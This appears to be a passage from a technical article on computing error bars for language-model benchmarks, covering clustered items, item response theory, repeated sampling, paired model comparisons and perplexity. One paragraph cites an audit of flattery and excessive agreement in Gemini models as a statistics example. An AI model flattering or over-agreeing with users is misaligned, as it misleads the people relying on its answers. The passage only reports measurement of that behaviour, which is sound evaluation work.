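In the ANSI escape data, weighting the human-labelled clusters equally reduced Mamba's success rate from 31% to 20%, which is outside the naive interval. This does not show that 31% was wrong, because it is an average over items, while 20% is an average over clusters. Equal weights make sense if cluster sizes depend only on how the benchmark was written, for example because a tester kept varying the requests that worked. If large clusters represent requests that users make more often, the average over items is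 the better estimate. In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) argue that the distribution of interest depends on the use case, so no single set of weights suits everyone.

An evaluator can keep the original weights and still account for clusters by using the clustered standard error, which changes the width of the interval but not the score.

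### Similar wording and similar scores

Ailem and colleagues found that results on different items of a benchmark correlate, partly because some items are similar in meaning and partly because models have common failure points, which can link items that look nothing alike. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures overlap in text and in model results separately, and reports that each measure reveals redundancy that the other misses.

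Items with similar text can have only weakly related scores. *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* tested this with the results of 66 models on four benchmarks. To shrink the benchmarks, the researchers discarded items that were close to others, then paired each discarded item with its nearest neighbour among those they kept. They measured an item's difficulty by the share of models that solved it. The correlation in difficulty between neighbours averaged 0.10 to 0.21, depending on the benchmark, compared with zero for random pairs.

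A correlation of 0.10 to 0.21 in difficulty would widen an error bar only slightly. If differences in difficulty make up a third of the variance of right-or-wrong scores, as in Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, that correlation corresponds to a ρ of about 0.03 to 0.07. In clusters of five, the design effect would be 1.1 to 1.3.

The researchers also compared each pair of neighbours with a control pair, made by replacing one neighbour with a random item of the same category and difficulty. On GPQA, the share of models with the same result on both items was 58.2% for neighbours and 57.7% for controls, and the difference was even smaller on two other benchmarks. Neighbours therefore seem to have similar results because they cover the same subject and are about equally hard. On GPQA, 95% of neighbours belonged to the same category, so category labels would reveal much of the same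 structure.

But most of these neighbours were not near-duplicates. Two items counted as close if their distance was among the smallest 20% of all distances, which includes many pairs that only share a topic. The Garak results suggest the connection can be much stronger when items are variants of a few templates.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. In *A Dual-Dimensional LLM Framework for Automated Item Incidental Content Similarity Analysis*, Huang, Zhang and Chang (2026) studied the answers of 35,278 people to a 36-item questionnaire about romantic relationships. They compared how similar two items' wording was with the correlation left between the answers after accounting for the trait being measured. The association was 0.06 for one measure based on shared words and −0.10 for another, but 0.50 when a language model judged the similarity.

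The figure of 0.50 may overstate how well a language model can find redundant items. The questionnaire measures two traits, anxiety and avoidance, but Huang and colleagues seem to have fitted a model with only one trait. Some of the remaining correlation between items could therefore reflect whether they measure the same trait, and a language model would easily tell anxiety items from avoidance items.

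### What educational testing looks for

Researchers in educational testing usually search for related items in the answers rather than the text. They start from item response theory, which predicts each answer from the test taker's ability and the item's difficulty. In its simplest version, the Rasch model, test taker m gets item i right with probability p, where

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ_m − b_i

Here θ_m is the test taker's ability and b_i is the item's difficulty. The model assumes local independence, meaning that two answers by the same test taker are unrelated once ability and difficulty are known. If test takers who do unexpectedly well on one item also do unexpectedly well on another, the two items are locally dependent.

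The usual check is the Q3 statistic, which Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. It is the correlation between two items' residuals across all test takers, where a residual is the actual score minus the predicted probability. *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) uses the common threshold of 0.2 and found two pairs of items that exceeded it in absolute value, at 0.24 and −0.23. It dismissed the negative pair after considering its sign and the content of the items. *The Course Difficulty Analysis Cookbook* (2025), which treats university courses as items, combines positively correlated pairs into single items and recalculates until no pair is above the threshold.

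An item's own score affects the ability estimate, which can distort that item's residuals. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) therefore leaves out both items of a pair when estimating ability, and sets its threshold by simulation instead of a fixed 0.2.

Calculating Q3 requires many test takers, which public leaderboards now provide. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, calculated it for more than 3,000 language models on five benchmarks. The share of item pairs with Q3 above 0.2 was 0.2% on GSM8K, 1.0% on HellaSwag and 2.1% on TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA had the most dependent scores of these three even though its text was the least clustered, as measured by the Hopkins statistic.

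Clustering can greatly increase the variance even if, as Li and colleagues conclude, strong dependence affects only a small subset of pairs. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions with ten per passage, only 0.9% of pairs share a passage, but that can nearly triple the variance. On HellaSwag's 5,600 items, a share of 1.0% means that the average item has about 56 partners above the threshold.

Some of these high correlations may be due to chance, because the models are not independent either. Many leaderboard entries are modified versions of a few base models, as Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Cartography*. If 3,000 models provided only as much information as 100 independent ones, the standard error of each correlation would be about 0.1, and about 2% of pairs would exceed 0.2 by chance.

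Hardy and colleagues looked for dependence in the scores of more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. They compared six ability structures that might explain the scores, such as one general ability or a separate ability for each benchmark. Some pairs of items remained correlated even after accounting for the best-fitting structure. The most flexible structures also fitted well when they randomly reassigned items to benchmarks, so benchmark labels explain only part of the dependence.

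### Why Q3 can miss dependence that matters

The naive interval can be too narrow even when Q3 is low. Suppose the same passages are hard for every model. The item difficulties b_i then account for the differences between passages, so no correlation remains in the residuals and Q3 is close to zero. But a new set of passages could still be harder or easier on average, which would change every model's score. In the earlier example of 100 passages, Q3 would then be close to zero despite a design effect of 2.71.

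Q3 detects only dependence that differs between models, for example because one model knows more about the subject of a passage than its overall ability would suggest. Testlet models estimate this part directly. "Testlet" is the educational-testing term for a cluster, and the model adds a term for each combination of test taker and testlet:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = θ_m − b_i + u_mt

Here u_mt is how much better or worse test taker m does on testlet t than ability and difficulty predict. At an accuracy of around 50%, if u has a standard deviation of 1 across testlets, the success rate has a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points. That corresponds to a ρ of about 0.17, before counting any difficulty that the items of a testlet share. An error bar for one model's score has to include both the variation in u and this shared difficulty.

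Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, applied a testlet model to 17 language models that graded students' answers to science questions. Each student answer was an item, and all answers to the same question formed a testlet. They followed Howard Wainer and colleagues' 2007 work on testlets. They wanted to estimate the models' grading ability and the difficulty of each student answer, so they did not use the testlet effects to calculate an error bar for a benchmark score.

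A testlet model requires the groups to be specified in advance, but the method in *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) does not. It places models and items in a shared space, where the distance between a model and an item affects the chance of a correct answer, in addition to ability and difficulty. Items that the same models unexpectedly answer correctly should end up close together, so an evaluator could look for clusters in that space instead of in the items' text.

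### Hierarchical models with given labels

When a benchmark has task labels, a hierarchical model can use them without a search for clusters. HiBayES, a framework from 2025, gives each group of items its own success rate, as the beta-binomial model does. It then uses partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves it further when the group has fewer items.

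*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) builds on this structure. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and law, and subdomains, such as Python and C++. The method shares information between subdomains of the same domain but treats domains as independent. The weight of each group comes from an operational profile, an explicit estimate of how often users bring each kind of task. This makes the estimand clear, whereas with equal weights for clusters found in text, the estimand depends on where an algorithm draws the boundaries.

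### Combining text and scores

Without labels, an evaluator can use embeddings to propose clusters and then compute the ordinary clustered standard error with them. The standard error grows if near-duplicates succeed and fail together, and stays about the same on average if similar wording is unrelated to performance. Unlike Q3, this method needs only one model and accounts for difficulty that items in a cluster share. The evaluator should choose the rule for forming clusters before looking at the scores, to avoid picking the one that gives the narrowest interval.

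Making clusters too small is a worse error than making them somewhat too large. Suppose an algorithm splits the ten questions on each of the 100 passages into two groups of five. The formula omits the covariances between the two groups and gives a design effect of about 1.76 instead of 2.71, so the interval is ±3.8 points when it should be ±4.7. If the algorithm instead merges the passages in random pairs, the estimated variance is still about right on average, and the 50 resulting clusters are enough for a reasonably stable estimate.

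## Repeated answers and comparisons between models

Evaluators also create dependence through the way they run benchmarks. Many run a benchmark several times, because a model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. The answers to each item then form a cluster, and treating these answers as independent makes the confidence interval too narrow. Most evaluators also give every model the same items, so the models' scores tend to rise and fall together. Treating these scores as independent usually makes the interval for the difference between two models too wide.

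### Pooling repeated answers

Let x be the model's chance of success on an item. For right-or-wrong scores, the variance of a single score s is the sum of the data noise D and the prediction noise P:

Var(s) = D + P, where D = Var(x) and P = E[x(1 − x)]

If the model answers each of n items K times, the prediction noise averages out over the K answers, but the data noise does not, because the items stay the same:

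Var(s̄) = (D + P/K) / n

An evaluator who pools all K × n answers and treats them as independent will calculate (D + P)/(Kn) instead. That divides the data noise by K too, as if every answer came from a new item. The true variance is larger by a factor of

(KD + P) / (D + P) = 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ = D / (D + P)

This is the usual design effect for clusters of size K. With ten answers per item and ρ = 1/3, it equals 4, so the pooled interval is half as wide as it should be.

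The remedy is to average each item's K answers, then apply the ordinary standard error formula to the n averages. The spread of those averages already reflects D + P/K, so no further correction is needed. The evaluation framework Inspect does this through its "epochs" setting, as Anthropic notes. If several items share a passage, clustering by passage also accounts for the repeated answers.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the error from pooling by running 16 models on 99 recent programming problems, five times per problem with each of two prompts. The median ρ between answers to the same problem was 0.74, and the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for a claim about new problems. For a claim about these 99 problems only, where the correct variance is P/(Kn), the same interval was about twice as wide as necessary.

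Having a judge model grade the same answer repeatedly has the same limitation. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), ten ratings of the same item were equivalent to between one and two independent ratings. Even for the model with the least correlated ratings, an unlimited number would be equivalent to only about two independent ones.

### How much repetition can gain

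In Miller's example of evenly spread difficulty, D is 1/12 and P is 1/6. With K answers per item, the variance of the score is (1/12 + 1/(6K))/n, compared with (1/4)/n for one answer. The ratio of the two is

(1 + 2/K) / 3

Two answers per item cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers cuts it below a third of its original value. The table shows the resulting intervals for 1,000 items and the intervals that pooling would give.

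| Answers per item | Variance relative to one answer | Correct 95% interval | Pooled 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | ±3.1 points | ±3.1 points |
| 2 | 0.67 | ±2.5 points | ±2.2 points |
| 4 | 0.50 | ±2.2 points | ±1.5 points |
| 6 | 0.44 | ±2.1 points | ±1.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0.33 | ±1.8 points | ±0 points |

Repeated answers can help much less on real benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues found that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most variable one. On average, a model passed or failed all five attempts on about 80% of the problems, which left little random variation to average out. The study used a fairly low sampling temperature of 0.3, and the gain would probably be larger at the higher temperatures common in other studies.

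New items reduce both kinds of noise, so when they are available, they are a better use of a fixed number of answers than repetition. Zhou and colleagues estimate that repetition becomes worthwhile on their benchmark when a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* reports that, for a fixed number of calls on MMLU, asking every question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then prompt wordings.

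When a model answers a multiple-choice question in its first token, without reasoning beforehand, the evaluator can eliminate the prediction noise. Miller recommends scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct token, which equals the average score over infinitely many sampled answers.

### Measuring the two kinds of noise

An evaluator needs at least two answers per item to separate D from P. The variation between answers to the same item gives an estimate of P. The variance of the item averages estimates D + P/K, so subtracting P/K leaves D. Wang shows that this subtraction is essential for comparisons between models, where D is often small. In a test with five answers per item on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, omitting the subtraction gave errors of about 70% in the data noise, and adding items did not reduce them.

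Some evaluators instead run the whole benchmark several times and use the standard deviation of the overall scores as the error bar. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of fewer than 100 command-line tasks, for doing this, because the spread between runs does not include data noise. This method is also an inefficient way to estimate prediction noise. For five runs of 100 coin-toss items, the variance estimated from the five overall scores has a typical error of about 70%, compared with about 3% when estimated from the answers to each item.

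### Why lowering the temperature is no substitute

The sampling temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its tokens. At temperature 0 the model always picks the most probable token, so its answers should not vary, which eliminates prediction noise. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce prediction noise, because doing so can turn it into data noise.

Suppose the model answers true-or-false questions with a single token, and its chance of being right at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature 0, it always correctly answers the questions where that chance is above 50% and always gets the others wrong. P falls from 1/6 to 0, but D rises from 1/12 to 1/4, so the total variance is still 1/4. This is the same as for one answer at temperature 1, but repeating the questions can no longer reduce it.

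Lowering the temperature can also change the score. Suppose the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly across questions from 1/3 to 1. Accuracy is then 67% at temperature 1 but 75% at temperature 0, because the chance is above 50% on three quarters of the questions. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls only from 1.5 to 1.4 points, while the score rises by 8 points. Temperature 0 is the right choice only if the evaluator wants to measure performance at that temperature.

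Wang observed the same kind of tradeoff on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. In comparisons between models, data noise was larger than prediction noise at temperature 0.2 and smaller at 0.8, but total noise was about the same at both temperatures.

### Two models on the same items

Most readers of a benchmark want to know which of two models is better. If models A and B answer the same items, the difference on item i is dᵢ = s_A,i − s_B,i, and

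Var(d) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B)

When both models find the same items hard, the covariance is positive and the difference varies less. The paired standard error is simply the ordinary formula applied to the differences:

SE_paired = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) ]

An unpaired analysis calculates the standard error of the difference as √(SE_A² + SE_B²), which omits the covariance. If the two scores have equal variances and a correlation of r, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by 1 − r. Anthropic reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between frontier models, which would narrow the interval by 16% to 45%. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five open models on four benchmarks and found that an unpaired analysis typically needed 2.15 times as many items as a paired one.

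For right-or-wrong items, only the items on which two models disagree provide evidence about which is better. Suppose that on 1,000 items, both models are right on 625, only A on 105, only B on 75 and neither on 195. A scores 73% and B 70%. The paired interval for the difference is 3 ± 2.6 points, so A is significantly better. The unpaired interval is 3 ± 4.0 points, which includes zero.

The models' separate 95% intervals, 70.2% to 75.8% and 67.2% to 72.8%, overlap even though the difference is significant. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) therefore recommends showing the interval of the paired difference for claims that one system beats another.

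The same covariance that narrows the interval for a difference between models widens the interval for an average over several models. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of flattery and excessive agreement in Google's Gemini models, tested eight model variants on 350 prompts under three conditions. The paper acknowledges that its tests treated the 8,830 responses as independent. With ρ = 0.171 between responses to the same prompt, the design effect is 5.15, and the paper estimates that its intervals are about 2.3 times too narrow. That factor is right for an average over all the responses, but the shared prompts make comparisons between variants more precise. When the paper compared model generations prompt by prompt, the differences remained highly significant.

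Pairing cancels difficulty that the models share, but not the luck of their separate attempts. With K answers per item from each model, the variance of the difference is

[ Var(x_A − x_B) + (P_A + P_B)/K ] / n

Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) reduce this random variation in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* by giving both models the same random numbers when they choose tokens. Two identical models then give the same answers, so their scores correctly show no difference. On three benchmarks, the method reached the same conclusions as independent sampling with up to 75% fewer samples. It works best for similar models, such as two versions of one base model, and requires a shared token vocabulary and control over the sampling.

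### Clusters in the differences

If the items form clusters, the evaluator applies the clustered standard error to the differences. With R_c as the sum of dᵢ − d̄ over the items in cluster c,

SE_paired,clustered = √(Σ R_c²) / n

When two models are compared on the same items, the relevant intraclass correlation is that of the differences between their scores. A passage that is equally hard for both models lowers both scores but leaves the difference unchanged, so a benchmark can have a large design effect for single scores and one close to 1 for a comparison. Clustering still matters if one model is better on some passages and the other is better on others.

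Both cases occur in Kotawala's analysis of ten leading open models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. Among the nine pairs of adjacent models in the ranking, the median design effect for clustering by subject was 1.9. Pairs whose scores correlated at 0.9 or higher had design effects below 1.4. The models ranked fourth and fifth had a design effect of 31.5, even though ρ was only 0.036, because each subject contains about 860 questions.

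Kotawala calls a gap resolved if the benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time, which requires a gap of about 2.8 standard errors. Clustering raised the number of unresolved pairs from four to six. The 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models went from about 15 standard errors to 2.6, which left it unresolved but still significant at the 5% level. The next gap, of 1.9 points, went from 4.0 standard errors to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

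For a claim about these 14 subjects only, in these proportions, the unclustered paired interval is the better choice.

### Wang's comparison of all pairs

Wang measured the size of paired noise in practice with the all-pairs method, which computes the paired standard error for every pair of models with results on a benchmark and plots it against accuracy. Where several answers per item are available, the method also separates data noise from prediction noise. Wang applied it to more than 100,000 pairs. The plots leave out pairs whose models differ by more than five standard errors, because it is already clear which model is better.

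On most benchmarks, the variance of the difference depended mainly on the accuracy p:

Var(d) ≈ p(1 − p)

This is also the variance of one model's score, so a difference has about the same standard error as a single score. Without pairing, the variance of the difference would be 2p(1 − p). The rule therefore implies a correlation of about 0.5 between models, in the middle of Anthropic's range.

Wang explains the rule with a simple model in which both models have the same chance u of solving an item, and u follows a Beta(p, 1 − p) distribution across items. Most items are therefore solved almost always or almost never. The mean of u is p and its variance is p(1 − p)/2, so the average prediction noise, E[u(1 − u)], is also p(1 − p)/2. The difference between the two models has variance p(1 − p), because their prediction noise adds and the data noise cancels when they share the same u.

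On multiple-choice tests such as MMLU, models that score near chance differ by more than the rule predicts, because their guesses are unrelated. Two results on SWE-bench Verified also deviated from the rule, because one system had filtered existing answers instead of generating new ones.

Wang also found that prediction noise is usually larger than data noise in paired comparisons, so averaging several answers can help much more in these comparisons than for a single score. The table gives Wang's approximate figures for two typical models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

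| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | Smallest significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per item | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per item | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, averaged answers | 1 to 2 points | 2 to 4 points |

An unpaired analysis can thus detect a difference of about 18 problems, while pairing and averaging together can detect one of three to seven.

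A second example compares two training runs that started from the same checkpoint, with progress measured on SWE-bench Verified. One run scored higher throughout, but the difference was not significant in the unpaired analysis. With pairing, it was 1.7 standard errors, still short of significance. When Wang also averaged each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. If all the noise had been prediction noise, averaging would have multiplied the 1.7 by √5, to 3.8, so very little of the noise can have been data noise. The averaged result describes a stretch of training rather than any single checkpoint.

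Averaging can also make unimportant differences statistically significant. If one model has a 60% chance of answering each true-or-false question correctly and another has a 61% chance, enough answers will show that the second is better. But if each model answered every question many times and submitted its most common answer, both would score practically 100%.

### What clustering would change

Wang's formulas treat items as independent. Wang acknowledges on the data page that several of the benchmarks, including SWE-bench, have clustered items and that correcting for this would widen the intervals.

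The effect of clustering depends on how many answers per item the evaluator averages. Clustering affects only the data noise, because the randomness in separate attempts is independent even when their items come from the same cluster. For SWE-bench Verified, the data page gives a paired standard error of 1.9 points with one answer per item; data noise alone would give 0.22 points. If clustering by repository multiplied the variance from data noise by ten, the standard error would rise only from 1.9 to 2.0 points with one answer per item, but from 0.22 to 0.70 points with unlimited answers.

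Ignoring clusters therefore causes little error on this benchmark with one answer per item, but could cause a large error when several answers per item are averaged. If the claim extends beyond the 12 repositories, a clustered standard error is most important for the very small differences that averaging seems to detect.

### One bar per model

Leaderboards usually give each model its own error bar. But ten models form 45 pairs, each with its own paired standard error, and ten error bars cannot in general represent these 45 standard errors. Some leaderboards combine all of a model's comparisons into one rating or compare every model with a fixed reference. Wang points out that both approaches lose information about how similar two particular models are.

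Quasi standard errors, which Firth and de Menezes proposed in 2004, are a more careful compromise. They assign each model a number v so that, for every pair of models A and B, v_A + v_B is as close as possible to the variance of the difference between them. In a pudding-ranking example in *Modelling rankings in R* (2018), the resulting standard errors were off by less than 0.8%.

This method fails when models come in families. Suppose there are two versions of one model and two of another, and the variance of the difference is 0.2 for two models in the same family and 4 for two models in different families. The two values of v in each family must add up to 0.2, so all four add up to 0.4. But if we pair each model with one from the other family, the values in each pair must add up to 4, so the same four values must add up to 8.

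Wang says that one error bar per model cannot work in general, but found the noise regular enough on most benchmarks to offer a rule of thumb. If the standard error of a difference is about the same as that of a single score, two models differ significantly when one's score lies outside the other's ordinary 95% interval. In the example with scores of 73% and 70%, this correctly identifies a significant difference, since 70% lies just below A's interval of 70.2% to 75.8%. The all-pairs comparison can show whether single error bars are meaningful on a given benchmark and which pairs are exceptions.

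Other data suggest the shortcut is useful but rough. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six small models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions. The paired standard error was about 1.3 points, while those of the single scores were 1.1 to 1.2, so the shortcut would be slightly too lenient. For closely related models it is much too strict. The seventh and eighth models in Kotawala's ranking have a correlation of 0.90, and the gap between them is about 4.5 standard errors. The shortcut, which assumes a correlation of 0.5, would put the gap at only about 2.

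Even correct paired intervals produce false alarms when a leaderboard involves many comparisons. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and found at least one "significant" difference among the six pairs in 19% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of pairs, reduced this to 4%. Among the six real models, five of the 15 differences were significant before this correction and three after it. In a similar reanalysis of nine models on MMLU in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking lacked statistical support.

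## When the tokens of an answer matter to the error bar

The corrections so far treat each answer as a single number, although a 1,000-token answer is a sequence of 1,000 dependent events. Most benchmark scores need no further correction for this dependence, but the correction can be large for scores that average over tokens, such as perplexity.

### How a model generates an answer

At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything it has written so far. It draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. This is autoregressive generation, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

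P(x₁, …, x_T | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(x_T | prompt, x₁, …, x_T₋₁)

A single sampled token can change the probabilities of all the tokens after it. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) gives the example of a model completing a sentence that begins "The sun". The word "also" is an unlikely continuation, but once the model has sampled it, "rises" becomes likely, because *The Sun Also Rises* is a well-known book title. Similarly, a wrong sign in the second line of a mathematics answer can make the remaining twenty lines wrong.

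### One score per answer

The n in the usual error-bar formula counts items, not tokens, so dependence between tokens does not by itself make the error bar too narrow.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 equally hard items, each answer has ten steps, and the score is the share of steps that are right, which averages 70%. If the steps succeeded or failed independently, the variance of an item's score would be 0.21/10 = 0.021 and the 95% interval would be ±0.9 points. If one early choice decided all ten steps, every answer would score 0 or 1, the variance would be 0.21, and the interval would be ±2.8 points. The ordinary formula already accounts for this dependence within answers because it uses the observed variance of the 1,000 scores, which is ten times as large in the second case, so the evaluator does not need to know which case applies.

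The formula requires that answers to different items have no covariance. Generating the answers introduces no covariance if the model starts each item in a fresh context and the random draws for one answer don't affect another. Items may still be correlated because they share a passage or a judge, but dependence between tokens doesn't cause that correlation.

Some evaluators put several questions into one prompt to save money. The model writes each answer with the earlier ones in its context, so each prompt is a cluster. With ten questions per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, and an interval of ±2.8 points calculated under independence should be ±3.9.

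If an agent carries memory from task to task, a wrong note saved after the third task can affect every later one. The whole run is then a single cluster, and an evaluator can't estimate the score's variance from it alone. The evaluator can instead divide the tasks into random groups, clear the memory before each group and cluster by group, but this measures an agent with a shorter memory, which may perform differently.

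The third exception is a score that counts tokens or steps rather than answers. If the evaluator in the example treated all 10,000 steps as independent, the interval would be ±0.9 points even when one early choice decides the whole answer. The word error rate, the standard measure in speech recognition, has the same problem because it divides total errors by total words. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) therefore groups the test utterances into blocks and resamples whole blocks.

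### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts existing text. The model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token. As *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) defines it, perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over all N tokens in all documents:

PPL = exp(L̄), where L̄ = −(1/N) Σ log P(token | earlier tokens in the same document)

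A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Loss computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats.

Here the tokens are the data, and their losses are correlated within a document because a document on an unfamiliar topic or in an unusual style has high losses throughout. Each document is therefore a cluster.

Consider a test set of 100 documents of 1,000 tokens each, with a correlation of ρ = 0.01 between the losses on any two tokens of the same document. The design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.01 ≈ 11, so the 100,000 tokens estimate the average loss about as precisely as 9,100 independent tokens would. If the average loss is 3 nats (a perplexity of 20.1) and token losses have a standard deviation of 3 nats, treating the tokens as independent gives a 95% interval for perplexity of 19.7 to 20.5. The correct interval is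 18.9 to 21.4. Intervals that ignore the correlation would contain the true perplexity only about 45% of the time.

Even a ρ of 0.01 implies that the documents' expected losses have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. Documents one standard deviation easier and harder than average would have perplexities of 15 and 27, respectively. Collections that mix code, news and fiction could easily vary more than that.

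The same 100,000 tokens are worth more when they come from more documents:

| Documents | Tokens per document | Design effect | Effective tokens | 95% interval for perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 101 | 990 | 16.7 to 24.2 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 11 | 9,100 | 18.9 to 21.4 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2.0 | 50,300 | 19.6 to 20.6 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1.1 | 91,700 | 19.7 to 20.5 |

These intervals treat the variances as known. The table also assumes that average loss does not depend on document length, which is unrealistic for very short extracts. A model predicts the first ten tokens of a document less accurately because it has little context for them, so the last row would measure a different ability from the other rows.

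An evaluator can compute the clustered standard error of L̄ without knowing ρ, using documents as the clusters. Exponentiating both ends of the interval for L̄ gives an interval for perplexity.

### Resampling documents and windows

Several 2026 papers use the cluster bootstrap instead, mostly to compare two models on the same text. The token losses are then paired, and their average difference is the log of the ratio of the two perplexities.

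In *GatedV*, Yu and Zhou (2026) tested a small change to the attention mechanism of language models. They scored one window of 256 tokens from each of 2,048 documents and resampled the documents 2,000 times. For their smaller model, the change reduced the loss by 0.0206 nats per token, with an interval of 0.0194 to 0.0219, which corresponds to a fall in perplexity of about 1.9% to 2.2%.

That interval treats the trained models as fixed. Across five pairs of training runs with different random seeds, the improvement ranged from 0.33% to 3.74%. For a claim about the method rather than these ten models, that range suggests an interval of very roughly ±1.8 percentage points around the average improvement of 2.0%. Yu and Zhou report the variation across documents and the variation across training runs separately, which is better than presenting the document interval alone.

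*Objective vs. Search* (2026) compared tokenisers. Different tokenisers can split the same document into different numbers of tokens, which makes perplexities per token incomparable, so the paper measured bits per byte of text. It drew 10,000 resamples from 47,384 documents, using the same documents for both models in each resample so that differences in document difficulty cancelled. All six intervals for the difference between the models excluded zero.

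Researchers who score a continuous stream of text can resample long blocks instead. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (Shen and Li, 2026) divides 10.5 million test tokens into 160 blocks of 65,536. A block that long contains many documents of ordinary length, so most of the dependence stays within blocks. Shen and Li state that their intervals don't cover differences between training seeds or unknown clusters, such as documents from one book.

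The number of blocks or windows can matter more to the error bar than the number of tokens. In *Squeezing the Cache, Preserving the Truth*, Dentamaro, Auteri and Pirlo (2026) tested ways to compress the memory in which a model stores its processing of earlier tokens. They scored 64 tokens in each of several long windows, one per book, and resampled windows rather than single tokens. Tokens in a window share their context, the state of the memory and the author's style, so resampling single tokens would give intervals that are too narrow.

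An earlier version of their work used six books and found that one of their methods had 0.69% higher perplexity than a competing method. With all eleven usable books in the test set, the difference was 0.10%, with an interval of about ±0.9%, which no longer supported the earlier conclusion.

For another pair of methods, Dentamaro and colleagues report a significant difference in perplexity of 0.52%, with an interval of 0.08% to 0.95%. But this interval comes from a percentile bootstrap with eleven clusters, which makes it too narrow for the reasons given earlier. Correcting for the small number of clusters would widen it by about 19% and bring its lower end almost to zero.

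### How strongly token losses are correlated

The example assumed that any two tokens in a document have the same correlation, however far apart they are. Real correlations fade with distance, though apparently slowly. Alabdulmohsin, Tran and Dehghani (2024), in *Fractal Patterns May Illuminate the Success of Next-Token Prediction*, measured this with the Hurst parameter, H. The variance of the sum of n token losses grows in proportion to n when tokens are independent (H = 0.5), and roughly as n^(2H) when H is above 0.5.

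They calculated token losses for the first 2,000 or so tokens of long documents and found a median H of about 0.70, with a range from 0.50 for lists of largely unrelated mathematics questions to 0.79 for code from GitHub. At H = 0.70, doubling the length of a document reduces the variance of its average loss by about 34%, compared with 50% for independent tokens. If the power law held exactly from the first token, 1,000 tokens would have a design effect of 1,000^0.4, or about 16. That is close to the 11 in the example, although H describes only how the variance changes with length, not how large it is.

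Text written by language models may need an even larger correction. In *A Tale of Two Structures*, Alabdulmohsin and Steiner (2025) found that model-written articles tended to have a higher H than human-written ones. A ρ estimated from human text could therefore be too low for generated text.

Comparisons between models may need less correction, because a surprising passage raises both models' losses. But the differences between their losses can still move together across documents in the same subject area. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated a training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open language model, after replacing a small part of the training text with documents they chose. They compared the log-probabilities of documents under the new model and the original. Papers from the arXiv repository that they had not inserted still became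 more likely under the new model, by 0.042 nats per token, because its training included other arXiv papers. This shift was larger than the extra 0.023 nats from training on a paper itself. Documents are therefore not independent units when the claim is about new subject areas.

*The Exceedance Design Effect* compared drawing sentences with drawing whole documents. It estimated ρ, the correlation between sentences of the same document in whether their scores fall below a cutoff, to be 0.063 at the 90% level and 0.050 at the 95% level. Single tokens would probably have a lower ρ, because a sentence averages out much of the noise in its tokens.

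When the resampled units are large, little dependence may remain between them. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared models on consecutive batches of Wikipedia text. Resampling runs of five or ten neighbouring batches gave intervals at most 1.09 times as wide as resampling single batches, which corresponds to a design effect of at most 1.2 between batches. This comparison does not show how much resampling single tokens would have understated the uncertainty.

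### Martingales and Azuma's inequality

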